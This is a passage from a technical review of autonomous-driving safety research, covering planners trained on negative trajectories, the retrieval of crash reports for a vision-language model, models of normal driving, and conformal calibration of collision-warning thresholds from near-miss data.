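Tian and colleagues train in two stages. They first show their model the bad trajectory with a written analysis of what went wrong, and train it to output the better one. In the second stage, the model proposes a group of trajectories for each scene. Each trajectory gets a reward $r$, and the training update depends on how it compares with the rest of the group:

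$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If $A$ is positive, training pulls the trajectory towards the good example. If $A$ is negative, training pushes it away from the bad example until the two are a set distance apart.

Part of the reward increases with distance from the bad trajectory, up to a limit. If the bad trajectory brakes late behind the van, swerving into the next lane could earn as much of this part as braking earlier. The rest of the reward has to discourage the swerve, through the PDM score and a term for ending near the good trajectory's endpoint.

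### Did the planners become safer?

Both studies tested their planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving scenes. A planner receives camera images and proposes a trajectory for the next four seconds, which an automatic evaluator scores. Zhang and colleagues also used navhard, a harder set that adds generated follow-up scenes to the recorded ones.

On navhard, Zhang and colleagues' planner scored 37.7 before any training on negatives. Training it for longer without negatives raised this to 38.2, and training with both new terms raised it to 40.4, so the negatives added 2.2 points. The headline improvement of 4.1% is relative to a score of 38.8 for BeyondDrive, which they rebuilt on their own network, so it isn't a comparison with the original system. For scale, a hand-written planner that doesn't have to interpret camera images scored 56.6.

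The gain of 2.2 points may also be overstated. The benchmark has no separate validation set, so Zhang and colleagues compared seven settings on navhard itself and based the reported gain on the best one. The other six averaged 39.3, which would halve the gain to 1.1 points.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer collisions. The next table compares Zhang and colleagues' planner with DriveWAM, a planner of the same basic design trained without negative examples. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

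| Part of the score | Recorded scenes: without / with negatives | Follow-up scenes: without / with negatives |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 96.8 / 96.6 | 79.5 / 79.2 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 88.7 / 94.4 | 75.8 / 78.0 |
| Time to collision | 95.6 / 96.0 | 75.7 / 75.3 |

The clearest improvement was in staying on the drivable area, while the collision score became slightly worse. The easier test set showed the same pattern. The drivable-area score rose from 96.7 to 98.4, but the collision score fell from 98.4 to 98.1. This may be because a replay gets road edges right, since they don't move, but can't show how other drivers would have reacted.

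Tian and colleagues found almost the opposite. When they added negatives to the first stage of training, the collision score rose from 98.2 to 98.8, closing about a third of the gap to 100. The TTC score rose from 95.2 to 98.4, but this was partly expected because TTC determined which examples were negative and helped to choose their replacements. The progress score fell from 81.1 to 80.4, and the score for staying on the drivable area fell from 97.0 to 96.8. The overall score rose from 87.8 to 88.3.

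The complete system scored 89.1, a total gain of 1.3 points. Of this gain, 0.5 came from using negative examples in the first stage, 0.2 from adding ordinary reinforcement learning, and 0.6 from using the good and bad trajectories, along with corrections of poor attempts, during reinforcement learning.

They also tested it on DeepAccident, a set of simulated scenes in which 948 of 2,496 samples contain a collision. Their model missed 18.1% of risky situations, compared with 35.3% for Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model from the family they built on. Its planned trajectories collided in 3.36% of cases, compared with 5.13% for Qwen2.5-VL. These are large differences, but they didn't compare against a version of their model trained without negative examples, so it is unclear how much those examples contributed.

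NAVSIM scores short plans, while a real car has to live with the results of its earlier decisions. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their planner in HUGSIM, a simulator where each action affects what happens next. Its score combines progress along the route with safety and comfort:

| Difficulty | DriveWAM, without negatives | With negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.0 | 81.7 |
| Medium | 16.1 | 15.8 |
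| Hard | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Extreme | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Overall | 27.2 | 30.6 |

The planner's whole improvement came from easy scenes. In harder scenes, where a safety constraint matters most, it did slightly worse than DriveWAM.

Zhang and colleagues describe one failure that closely resembles the van example. The human driver overtook a stopped vehicle on the left. Their planner drove straight into the vehicle, while DriveWAM slowed down behind it. The way they chose negatives may explain the collision. An overtaking path moves about a lane's width to the side, so a path straight into the vehicle could easily average more than 1 m from it. The search would then have excluded the straight path, and the planner would never have been trained on this collision as a negative example.

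### Using real crashes and near-misses

Patrikar and colleagues used real crashes, in the form of about 1,400 reports from the US road safety agency NHTSA. They did not train a model on the reports. Instead, their system looks up similar cases and shows them to GPT-4o, a language model that can also interpret images. The process has four steps:

1. Language models turn each crash report, and each scene from a set of ordinary driving logs, into short descriptions of the car, the obstacles and the road.
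2. For a proposed manoeuvre, the system describes the current scene in the same way.
3. It compares the descriptions part by part, adds up the weighted similarities and retrieves the closest cases.
4. GPT-4o reads these cases, including whether they ended in a crash, and labels the manoeuvre "unsafe", "safe" or "reasonable". A "safe" manoeuvre is legal and physically safe, but not one that a reasonable driver would choose.

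The third step can easily retrieve the wrong case. Suppose the car wants to change lanes to avoid the van while a motorcyclist is alongside. With equal weights, an uneventful lane change past a parked van might match the road at 0.9, the car's action at 0.9 and the obstacles at 0.6, for an average of 0.8. A crash with a motorcyclist on another kind of road might match at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, for an average of 0.7. The uneventful case ranks higher, although the motorcyclist is what makes the manoeuvre dangerous. (These numbers are invented.)

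People labelled 1,275 combinations of scene and manoeuvre for the test, with 425 in each class. Because the system ran with and without the crash reports, the test shows what they added:

| Cases available to GPT-4o | Reasonable manoeuvres recognised | Unsafe manoeuvres recognised | Miss rate for unsafe manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% | 28% |
| Ordinary driving | 27% | 68% | 32% |
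| Ordinary driving and crash reports | 53% | 50% | 50% |

Adding crash reports to the ordinary driving data made the system less cautious. It recognised about 110 more of the 425 reasonable manoeuvres but missed about 76 more of the 425 unsafe ones. Patrikar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o treats the lack of a crash report closely matching the scene as weak evidence that the manoeuvre is safe. They expect the problem to shrink with more reports.

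These figures don't show whether the crash reports helped the system distinguish safe from unsafe manoeuvres or just made it less likely to label anything "unsafe". The system produces only three labels rather than a numerical risk score, so engineers can't adjust a threshold until both versions have the same false-alarm rate and then compare their miss rates.

With only ordinary driving cases, the system did worse than with no cases at all. Its miss rate rose from 28% to 32%, and the share of reasonable manoeuvres it labelled "unsafe" rose from 37% to 41%.

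The best results came from a version that also considers alternative manoeuvres and looks up cases for each. It still recognised 53% of reasonable manoeuvres, but the share of unsafe manoeuvres that it misclassified as reasonable fell from 36% to 24%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Patrikar and colleagues note that models of this kind handle exact positions and rights of way poorly. A newer model might make better use of the same reports.

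By far the largest reported gain comes from the University of Michigan. In July 2026, University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* reported that training on near-misses as well as crashes had improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90%. The near-misses came mainly from simulation. According to the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars*, the researchers generated the training situations and prioritized the most valuable ones. They then tested the approach at Mcity, the university's test track.

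Neither announcement defines "safety performance" or identifies the baseline. A 90% improvement in the crash rate would reduce ten crashes to one over the same distance, but a 90% improvement on some other scale could be much less impressive. A code archive, *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"* (2024), may belong to the same project, although neither announcement mentions it.

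The study also seems to compare training on both crashes and near-misses with training on crashes alone, rather than with training on normal driving. According to University of Michigan Engineering, engineers' instinct is to train on as much crash data as possible, but Henry Liu, the director of Mcity, says that training works better with both crashes and near-misses. Liu also sees near-misses as successes, because the vehicle avoided a crash. A car may learn from such an example how to get out of trouble, but the example doesn't show which manoeuvres a safety filter should forbid.

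Takeovers are another source of real negatives. Tian and colleagues' planner, SpanVLA, learns from takeovers and from how drivers recovered. It scored 40.1 on navhard, almost the same as Zhang and colleagues' planner with rule-made negatives. But SpanVLA uses several cameras and a different kind of network, so these scores don't show which labels are better.

### Learning what normal driving looks like

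The generalised surrogate safety measure, which Jiao and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no labelled crashes or near-misses for training. It learns from everyday driving how much space road users normally leave between them in a given context, and scores unusually small gaps as risky.

A fixed distance limit would treat all 10 m gaps alike, though such a gap can be alarming or ordinary depending on the traffic. Suppose that 1% of cars closing on another at 5 m/s on a city street come within 10 m of it, compared with half of the cars in a slow queue. The grade described earlier, the number of comparable encounters at which the gap has an even chance of being the smallest, is then 69 for the city street and 1 for the queue.

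Jiao and colleagues tested the measure on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. A basic version that uses only the vehicles' current motion achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9 and a median warning time of 2.6 s. Adding more context improved the results.

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous cases that set off an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises this trade-off in one number, and a perfect score is 1.

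An area of 0.9 is a good result, but precision, the share of alarms that are correct, also depends on how common dangerous situations are in the test. An area of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that 90% of alarms on the road would be correct. In the earlier table, where 1% of situations are dangerous, only 15% of the filter's alarms are correct. If half of all situations were dangerous, 95% of the same filter's alarms would be correct.

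The median warning time of 2.6 s is useful but leaves little room for a slow response. A car at 20 m/s travels 52 m in that time. If a human driver takes one second to react, the car has 32 m left and must brake at 6.3 m/s² to stop within that distance. An automated system could start braking sooner and brake more gently, but half of the warnings gave less than 2.6 s.

A model of normal spacing doesn't depend on the driver's reaction, as the triggers behind near-miss logs do, because the gap shrinks whether or not the driver reacts. The test doesn't fully show this advantage, since naturalistic studies use the same triggers to find the events.

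Other researchers infer explicit constraints from acceptable driving. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) fits a decision tree around good demonstrations and turns it into logical rules. A rule might allow a car to drive at up to 15 m/s if the gap is at least 20 m, or at up to 8 m/s if it is at least 6 m. Engineers can read and correct these rules, which is difficult with a neural network. But the limits depend on what the demonstrators did. If none drove faster than 15 m/s, the tree may classify 16 m/s as unsafe.

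Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, use a neat property of average costs. They describe each safe way of driving by the averages of certain features, and assume that safety means keeping some weighted sums of these averages below fixed limits. Nobody needs to know the weights. If two ways of driving have costs $C_1$ and $C_2$, both at most $b$, then any mixture of the two also stays within the limit:

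$$\lambda C_1 + (1-\lambda)C_2 \le b \qquad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Suppose one safe driver brakes hard twice an hour and never follows closely, while another never brakes hard but follows closely for 60 seconds an hour. Any policy that averages one hard braking and 30 seconds of close following per hour must also be safe. A policy that averages two hard brakings and 60 seconds of close following might be safe too, but the demonstrations don't prove it, so the method rules that policy out.

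Lindner and colleagues mix averages instead of actual states, so they avoid the problem that Cao and colleagues' racing method has with an obstacle that cars can pass on either side. Passing it on the left on half of all trips and on the right on the other half is safe. But the constraint limits only the average cost, so it can still allow a rare severe event.

Later methods often also use some evidence of bad driving. Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues (2024) add automatically marked violations to the human trajectories, and Cao and colleagues (2025) add failed laps. Seo and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the original idea and learn their constraint from safe drives alone. They still need drives that perform well but may break the rules, so that the policy can learn to drive faster or more efficiently.

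### Rare but safe, common but dangerous

A model of normal driving rates behaviour as risky if it is unusual, while a classifier trained on near-misses and unlabelled driving rates it as risky if it is more common before near-misses. These invented figures show where the two ratings differ. Assuming that 1% of all situations are dangerous, the classifier's risk is 1% times the behaviour's share of near-miss data divided by its share of unlabelled driving.

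| Situation | Share of ordinary driving | Share of near-misses | Risk from the near-miss classifier | Rarity in ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing fast on stopped traffic | 0.01% | 0.8% | 80% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Following 0.6 s behind another car | 20% | 40% | 2% | 1 in 5 |
| Passing a parked lorry slowly, 30 cm away | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Load falling from a trailer ahead | 0.001% | None logged | 0% | 1 in 100,000 |

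Both approaches identify the first situation as dangerous. Normal driving data help most with the falling load, because the danger is unusual even though it resembles no near-miss in the log. The near-miss classifier assigns it zero risk.

The slow pass is rare but safe. A score based only on rarity could rule it out and leave the car stuck behind the lorry, whereas the near-miss classifier correctly rates it as low risk. The classifier would also give a low risk to a car putting two wheels off the road to let an emergency vehicle pass, as long as the near-misses don't include many similar manoeuvres.

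Close following is dangerous, but a model of normal driving can't detect the danger because one driver in five follows closely. Near-miss data show that the risk is 2%, twice the average, which is useful for teaching a planner to keep its distance. But 2% is far below a veto threshold of 60%, so neither approach would forbid close following.

Jiao and colleagues' measure can handle the slow pass better than simple rarity does, because it compares the gap with those in similar contexts. Among cars creeping past parked lorries, 30 cm may be quite normal. But if nearly everyone on one motorway follows at 0.6 s during rush hour, a model that takes the road and the time into account will learn that this is the normal gap there. Extra context removes some false alarms, but it also makes the model classify bad habits as normal when many drivers share them.

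Methods that learn from acceptable driving assume that the demonstrations are safe, but an unlabelled log of ordinary driving includes people who run red lights and look at their phones. Rare violations have little effect on a model of what is normal, but they can do more harm to a method that treats everything in the log as safe, because a single drive through a red light would extend the range of behaviour it allows.

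Patrikar and colleagues come closest to comparing the two approaches on the same data. They tested their system on the same manoeuvres with ordinary driving data alone and with crash reports added. However, the system retrieves examples for a language model, which is very different from learning a risk score. None of the studies discussed here trains a near-miss classifier and a model of normal driving on the same logs and then tests both on the same crashes. A useful comparison would set both models' thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate, then count how many conflicts of each type each model misses.

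Until someone runs that test, scarce near-misses are probably best used to check a score and set its threshold. Ordinary driving can supply most of the training data because it is plentiful and covers situations missing from near-miss logs. Near-misses are harder to replace when engineers need to know how high the score gets before something goes wrong.

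## How is a threshold calibrated on near-miss logs, and what does it guarantee?

Engineers can set a model's threshold using near-misses that it was not trained on. They score these near-misses with the model and put the threshold below nearly all of the scores. If new dangerous situations resemble the old ones, few of them will score below the threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for calculating how few, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies it to systems that warn drivers and robot operators.

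The calibration set must contain only near-misses held back from training. A network can memorise its training examples, so calibrating on their scores would set the threshold too high, and the system would miss more danger than its designers expect.

### Ranking a new situation among the near-misses

Luo and colleagues use a safety score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car, where higher means safer. Reversing its sign turns it into a risk score. With $M$ near-misses in the calibration set, their algorithm then works as follows:

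1. The model scores all $M$ near-misses.
2. On the road, the model scores the new situation, and the system counts how many near-misses scored higher. Call this number $N$.
3. The system computes $q = (N+1)/(M+1)$.
4. It warns if $q \le 1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise stays silent.

The system breaks ties at random. In effect, it warns unless the new situation looks safer than nearly all the near-misses.

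To see how often this rule misses danger, suppose the new situation really is dangerous. Under exchangeability, it could have appeared anywhere among the calibration cases, so it is equally likely to have any rank. Each value of $N$ from 0 to $M$ therefore has probability $1/(M+1)$, and the miss rate is the share of these values for which the system stays silent. Luo and colleagues prove that this share is at most

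$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}$$

To promise a target miss rate $\alpha$, they therefore set $\varepsilon = \alpha - 1/(M+1)$. With this setting, the system stays silent only if

$$N > (1-\alpha)(M+1)$$

For a target of 5%, the result depends heavily on the number of near-misses:

- **19 near-misses:** $N$ would have to exceed 0.95 × 20 = 19, which is impossible. The system always warns, and a veto based on it would forbid every manoeuvre.
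- **30 near-misses:** $N$ has to exceed 0.95 × 31 = 29.45. The system stays silent only if the new situation looks safer than all 30, which happens to a dangerous situation with probability 1/31, or 3.2%.
- **99 near-misses:** $N$ has to exceed 0.95 × 100 = 95. The system stays silent for 96, 97, 98 and 99, which are four of the 100 possible ranks, so the miss rate is 4%.

With 30 near-misses, the threshold is the lowest of their scores. If that score is 0.35, the system would warn about the lane change in the van example, which scored 0.40, but allow firm braking, which scored 0.10. With 99 near-misses, the threshold is the fourth-lowest score.

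The bound is slightly stricter than necessary. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, count the ranks exactly. With $M$ near-misses, the lowest miss rate they can guarantee without always warning is $1/(M+1)$. If a system has 19 near-misses and stays silent only when a situation looks safer than all of them, it misses one dangerous situation in 20, or exactly 5%. With 99 near-misses and the same 5% limit, exact counting lets the system stay silent at five ranks instead of four.

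Better scoring cannot make up for having too few near-misses. Luo and colleagues prove that a warning rule that uses only ranks and guarantees a miss rate of at most $\alpha$ must have a false-alarm rate of at least $1-(M+1)\alpha$, where $M$ is the number of near-misses. With nine near-misses and a 5% target, the false-alarm rate is at least 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 50%. They suggest about 30 near-misses for a 5% target.

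### What counts as one near-miss

The calculation uses only dangerous situations, so engineers don't need to know how common danger is. They can collect near-misses wherever they are easiest to find, as long as the calibration set represents the kinds of danger on the road. If the log contains no drivers who fail to react, for example, engineers can't use it to calibrate a threshold for them.

If driving is scored ten times per second, a three-second near-miss produces 30 scores. These scores are closely related because they come from one event, so using them as 30 calibration cases would make the data look far more informative than they are. Engineers therefore have to choose one score per event.

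Feldman and colleagues have a person watch a robot and stop it as soon as its behaviour looks unsafe, and their method records only the state at that moment. A new state's risk score depends on how close it is to the nearest stopped state. The method calibrates the threshold by comparing each stopped state with the others, so it doesn't need a separate calibration set. This is useful when there are only about 25 failures to learn from.

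A driver who gets a warning at the moment of danger may have no time to act on it. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) therefore counts an unsafe flight as missed if the system doesn't flag it a set time in advance. For near-misses on the road, engineers could use the score from one second before the driver reacted, which would also keep the hard braking out of it. The flight-test system gives the pilot a number that can be compared directly with the target miss rate. In terms of a risk score, that number is

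$$\frac{1 + \text{near-misses that scored no higher than the present situation}}{M+1}$$

If three of 99 near-misses scored no higher than the present situation, the number is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 4%. The pilot should abort if this number exceeds the chosen miss rate.

### One fixed threshold can be worse than the average

The miss rate of 1/31 is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. But they collect only one set, and every car in the fleet uses the resulting threshold. If the 30 near-misses happen to be unusually obvious, all their scores are high and the threshold is too high for the whole fleet.

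*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) describes how much the true miss rate varies from one calibration set to another. If the calibration cases are independent and the threshold is the $j$-th lowest of $M$ scores, the true miss rate follows a $\text{Beta}(j,\ M+1-j)$ distribution, with an average of $j/(M+1)$. In the paper's example, with 30 cases and a 10% target, the threshold is the third-lowest score. The average miss rate is 3/31 = 9.7%, but there is a 15% chance that the threshold misses more than 15% of cases and a 4% chance that it misses more than 20%.

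A short argument gives the number of near-misses needed for confidence in one fixed threshold. Let $s$ be the score that exactly 5% of dangerous situations fall below. If the threshold is the lowest of $M$ scores, it misses more than 5% only when it lies above $s$, and this requires all $M$ near-misses to have scored above $s$. Each does so with probability 0.95, so if they are independent,

$$P(\text{miss rate} > 5\%) = 0.95^M$$

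For 30 near-misses, this is 21%. To bring it down to 5%, engineers need

$$M \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

which means 59 near-misses. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, derive the same number. They also cover thresholds above the lowest score. If the threshold is the $j$-th lowest score, it misses more than a share $\alpha$ only when fewer than $j$ near-misses fall in the lowest-scoring share $\alpha$ of dangerous situations:

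$$P(\text{miss rate} > \alpha) = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\binom{M}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{M-i}$$

For a 5% target, this gives:

| Near-misses | Threshold | Average miss rate | Chance that this threshold misses more than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Lowest score | 5.0% | 38% |
| 30 | Lowest score | 3.2% | 21% |
| 59 | Lowest score | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| 99 | Fourth-lowest score | 4.0% | 26% |
| 99 | Second-lowest score | 2.0% | 3.9% |

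With 99 near-misses, setting the threshold at the fourth-lowest score satisfies the average guarantee. Engineers who want 95% confidence in their own threshold have to use the second-lowest score, which produces more false alarms.

An even simpler practice is to choose the threshold that misses 5% of the calibration cases and expect it to miss 5% on the road. When Tong and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 data sets, only about half of the resulting thresholds met the target. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data to estimate the error, did no better.

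### How many near-misses does certainty cost?

Luo and colleagues compare their average guarantee with a fixed-threshold guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an observed frequency can stray from the true one. To show with confidence $1-\delta$ that the miss rate is at most $\alpha$, this inequality requires

$$M \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\alpha^2}$$

For a 5% target and 95% confidence, that is 600 near-misses, and the threshold must not miss any of them. Luo and colleagues describe the inequality as the tightest possible apart from constant factors, but the argument above needs only 59. Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful here because it doesn't use the fact that the miss rate is close to zero. The difference grows quickly as the target gets stricter:

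| Target miss rate | Average guarantee, exact count | One fixed threshold, 95% confidence | Same confidence, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 1,497,867 |

Confidence in a fixed threshold therefore requires about three times as many near-misses as the average guarantee, which seems reasonable for a fleet. Luo and colleagues argue that the average guarantee can reassure individual drivers, who rarely face more than one serious danger, but accept that it may be less reassuring to a company with many vehicles.

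The average guarantee requires only that each new situation is exchangeable with the calibration cases, even if several new situations resemble one another. The calculation that gives 59 cases makes the stronger assumption that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Ramos and colleagues show that dependence among calibration cases changes the distribution of the miss rate, so 59 near-misses from a few similar junctions would not provide the same confidence.

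Recent papers increasingly aim for the stronger guarantee. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that methods with a separate calibration set can provide it easily. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses it because one calibration set stays fixed while the car drives. Its correction comes from Hoeffding's inequality, so a 5% target at 95% confidence would again need about 600 cases. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) instead uses the exact distribution, which suits scarce near-misses better. Its method can also set a threshold for the errors observed over a fixed number of future cases, which a fleet could check against its own records.

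### What happened in tests

Luo and colleagues tested their method on two sets of recorded driving: nuScenes, with 952 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, and Lyft, with about 16,000 25-second scenes. A neural network predicted where other road users would go, and the system warned if a predicted path came too close. Because trajectories from the same scene are related, the researchers drew only one from each. The calibration sets contained 50 to 70 dangerous cases for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft.

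The researchers averaged their results over 100 random splits of the data. The miss rates were close to the targets and within the theoretical bound, and the false-alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%.

Individual splits varied much more. For a target of 6% on the Lyft data, the variance of the miss rate was 0.0014, which Luo and colleagues call very low. That is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so miss rates of 2% or 10% would not be unusual. Some of this variation comes from the choice of test cases and some from the threshold itself. The average over 100 splits is a poor guide to how well any one threshold worked.

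A situation counted as "dangerous" if the distance to another road user fell below a chosen value, and nobody reviewed these cases to confirm that they were near-misses. The calculation shortened distances in the direction of travel, so that vehicles ahead counted as closer. In some of the nuScenes tests, the cut-off was 25, and sideways distances were in units of about 1 m, so a car 20 m directly to the side would count as dangerous. If each of the 105 scenes in the calibration split supplied one trajectory, as the description implies, about half to two-thirds of them counted as dangerous.

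This definition also made the task easier, because the label was the true future distance and the score was a prediction of that same distance. A score learned from near-misses has to reflect danger that no single distance defines. The tests support the ranking argument, but the low false-alarm rate probably wouldn't carry over to reviewed near-misses.

A second experiment shows that the miss guarantee depends little on the score. A neural network estimated a simulated robot's chance of successfully picking up objects. With a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of failures and gave false alarms for 11% of successful picks. Raising the target to 10% increased missed failures to 10% and reduced the false-alarm rate to 4%.

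The researchers then replaced the network's estimate with a random number. The miss rate stayed within its limit, because a random score is also equally likely to take any rank. But the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%, so the system warned about almost everything. When they instead mixed the estimate with random noise, the miss rate still stayed within its limit, and false alarms increased with the amount of noise.

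A miss guarantee is therefore no evidence that a risk score is good. The false-alarm rate is better evidence, and measuring it requires logs of safe driving as well as near-misses.

### Thresholds that adapt to the scene

In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) extend the method to planned manoeuvres. They draw a planned trajectory on a front-camera image and ask a vision-language model whether it is safe. They count a trajectory as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds causes a collision in a simulator. They aimed to flag 90% of unsafe frames.

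Marques and colleagues tried two models, which on their own flagged only 4.6% and 39.1% of the unsafe frames. To get a better risk score, they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representation, then compared two ways of setting the threshold.

The first, like Luo and colleagues' method, uses one threshold for all scenes. The second sets a provisional threshold for each scene from unsafe calibration frames, giving more weight to frames that resemble the scene. It then uses a separate set of frames to find a single correction that shifts all the provisional thresholds, so that the average target should still hold.

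| Method | Model | Unsafe frames flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | Qwen | 77.5% | 27.7% |
| One threshold | Cosmos | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Adapted to the scene | Qwen | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Adapted to the scene | Cosmos | 88.4% | 44.5% |

Under exchangeability, the single threshold should also have flagged about 90%. It flagged fewer because the test scenarios were new, so exchangeability did not hold. Frames from the same drive were also related. The data set's 40,455 frames came from only 90 simulated drives in 30 scenarios, so they provided far less independent evidence than 40,455 unrelated frames would have.

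Adapting the threshold brought the results close to the target, but about half of the safe frames then set off an alarm. With the Qwen model, about 75% of the alarms were false, even though unsafe frames were unusually common in this test, at 16% of the total. A lower single threshold would also have flagged more unsafe frames. Marques and colleagues don't report how many false alarms it would have caused at the same miss rate, so it isn't clear how much the adaptation itself helped.

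Some warning systems adjust their thresholds without calibrating them on dangerous cases. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) uses conformal prediction to quantify the uncertainty in its forecasts and adjusts the warning threshold with a method inspired by manufacturing quality control. A guarantee that forecasts fall within certain ranges does not by itself limit the share of dangerous situations that get no warning.

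### A separate guarantee for rain

An overall miss rate can hide poor results in uncommon conditions. Suppose 85% of dangerous situations happen on dry roads and 15% on wet roads. A system that misses 2% of the dry ones and 22% of the wet ones has an overall miss rate of

$$0.85 \times 2\% + 0.15 \times 22\% = 5\%$$

and meets a 5% target. Luo and colleagues named a guarantee that holds whether or not it is raining as future work.

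The standard solution is to calibrate each condition separately, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. For example, engineers set one threshold from wet-road near-misses and another from dry-road near-misses. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026) states that the guarantee then holds for each group, provided that the rule assigning cases to groups doesn't depend on the calibration data. Engineers therefore can't use the calibration scores to choose the group boundaries that give the best results.

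Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested separate thresholds on a related problem, the objects that a camera system fails to detect. The system reports an object when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Taylor and colleagues wanted it to miss at most 20% of objects on average in each kind of weather. For $n$ calibration images, they chose the highest threshold that satisfied

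$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R + \frac{1}{n+1} \le 20\%$$

where $\hat R$ is the average share of objects missed per image. The second term treats the next image as if the system might miss everything in it. With 99 images, $\hat R$ can be at most 19.2%.

On photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, a detector with a single threshold missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and its miss rate there exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random splits. Using a separate threshold for each condition kept the average miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in all four, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. In another data set, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds met the target, but with 43 to 117 false detections per image. The confidence scores at night evidently did not separate real objects from false detections well enough for any threshold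 to be effective.

Taylor and colleagues therefore propose choosing $\lambda$, the number of false alarms that is acceptable to avoid one miss, instead of a miss rate. If the system's probabilities are accurate, it should report a possible object whenever its probability is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$. Accepting 19 false alarms to avoid one miss gives a threshold of 5%. This makes the trade-off explicit but removes the guarantee on the miss rate, which they plan to restore in later work.

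Separate thresholds also require the car to detect which condition it is driving in. Taylor and colleagues found that their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog. If the car classifies fog as clear weather, it will use the wrong threshold, and the guarantee for fog will no longer apply.

The number of near-misses is an even harder limit. If 15% of near-misses happen on wet roads, engineers need about 390 near-misses to obtain 59 wet ones. The problem is worse for rare types of conflict, such as those with parked vehicles or obstacles, for which the 100-Car study recorded only 11 near-crashes. Even if engineers used all 11 for calibration and none for training, the lowest average miss rate they could guarantee without always warning would be 1/12, or 8.3%. The lowest miss rate they could guarantee for one fixed threshold at 95% confidence would be 24%.

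Each additional condition also adds a chance that a threshold will miss its target. With ten conditions and 95% confidence in each, the chance that all ten thresholds meet their targets may be only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Engineers would need about 104 near-misses per condition to be 95% confident that all ten thresholds keep the miss rate to 5% or less.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, describe the same problem in aircraft design, where engineers want separate error estimates for different parts of an aircraft but have few measurements for some of them. They recommend a guarantee for the single calibrated model because the average guarantee is not very informative when the calibration set is small. Their method shows how large the uncertainty is, but it cannot make up for the missing data.

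*Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proposes limiting the average risk over groups. In the wet-road example, if the two conditions count equally, the average miss rate is (2% + 22%)/2 = 12%, so the system would fail a 5% target. This gives rare conditions more influence without fully guaranteeing the target for each. But good results in several easy conditions can still offset poor results in one, so engineers would have to check the miss rate in rain separately.

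## What must be added before the threshold works as a hard constraint?

A calibrated threshold limits how often a car fails to recognise a dangerous situation, but the car can recognise the danger and still crash. Luo and colleagues count a situation as unsafe if it would end badly without a warning. Their guarantee limits missed warnings in these situations but does not ensure that warnings come early enough to act on.

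Suppose the car approaching the broken-down van at 20 m/s takes 0.5 s to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

$$20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3\ \text{m}.$$

If the threshold corresponds to a time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 s, the system reacts 30 m from the van. The car covers 10 m before the brakes act, which leaves 20 m, and it hits the van at

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 20} = 12.6\ \text{m/s},$$

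or about 45 km/h. The system didn't miss the danger, but it recognised it 13 m too late.

A longer TTC limit would prevent this crash, but no single limit suits every speed. With the same brakes and delay, the car needs a TTC of 1.3 s at 10 m/s, 2.2 s at 20 m/s and 3.0 s at 30 m/s. A limit of 3.0 s at all speeds would require a car travelling at 10 m/s to react 30 m from the van, although it can stop in 13 m.

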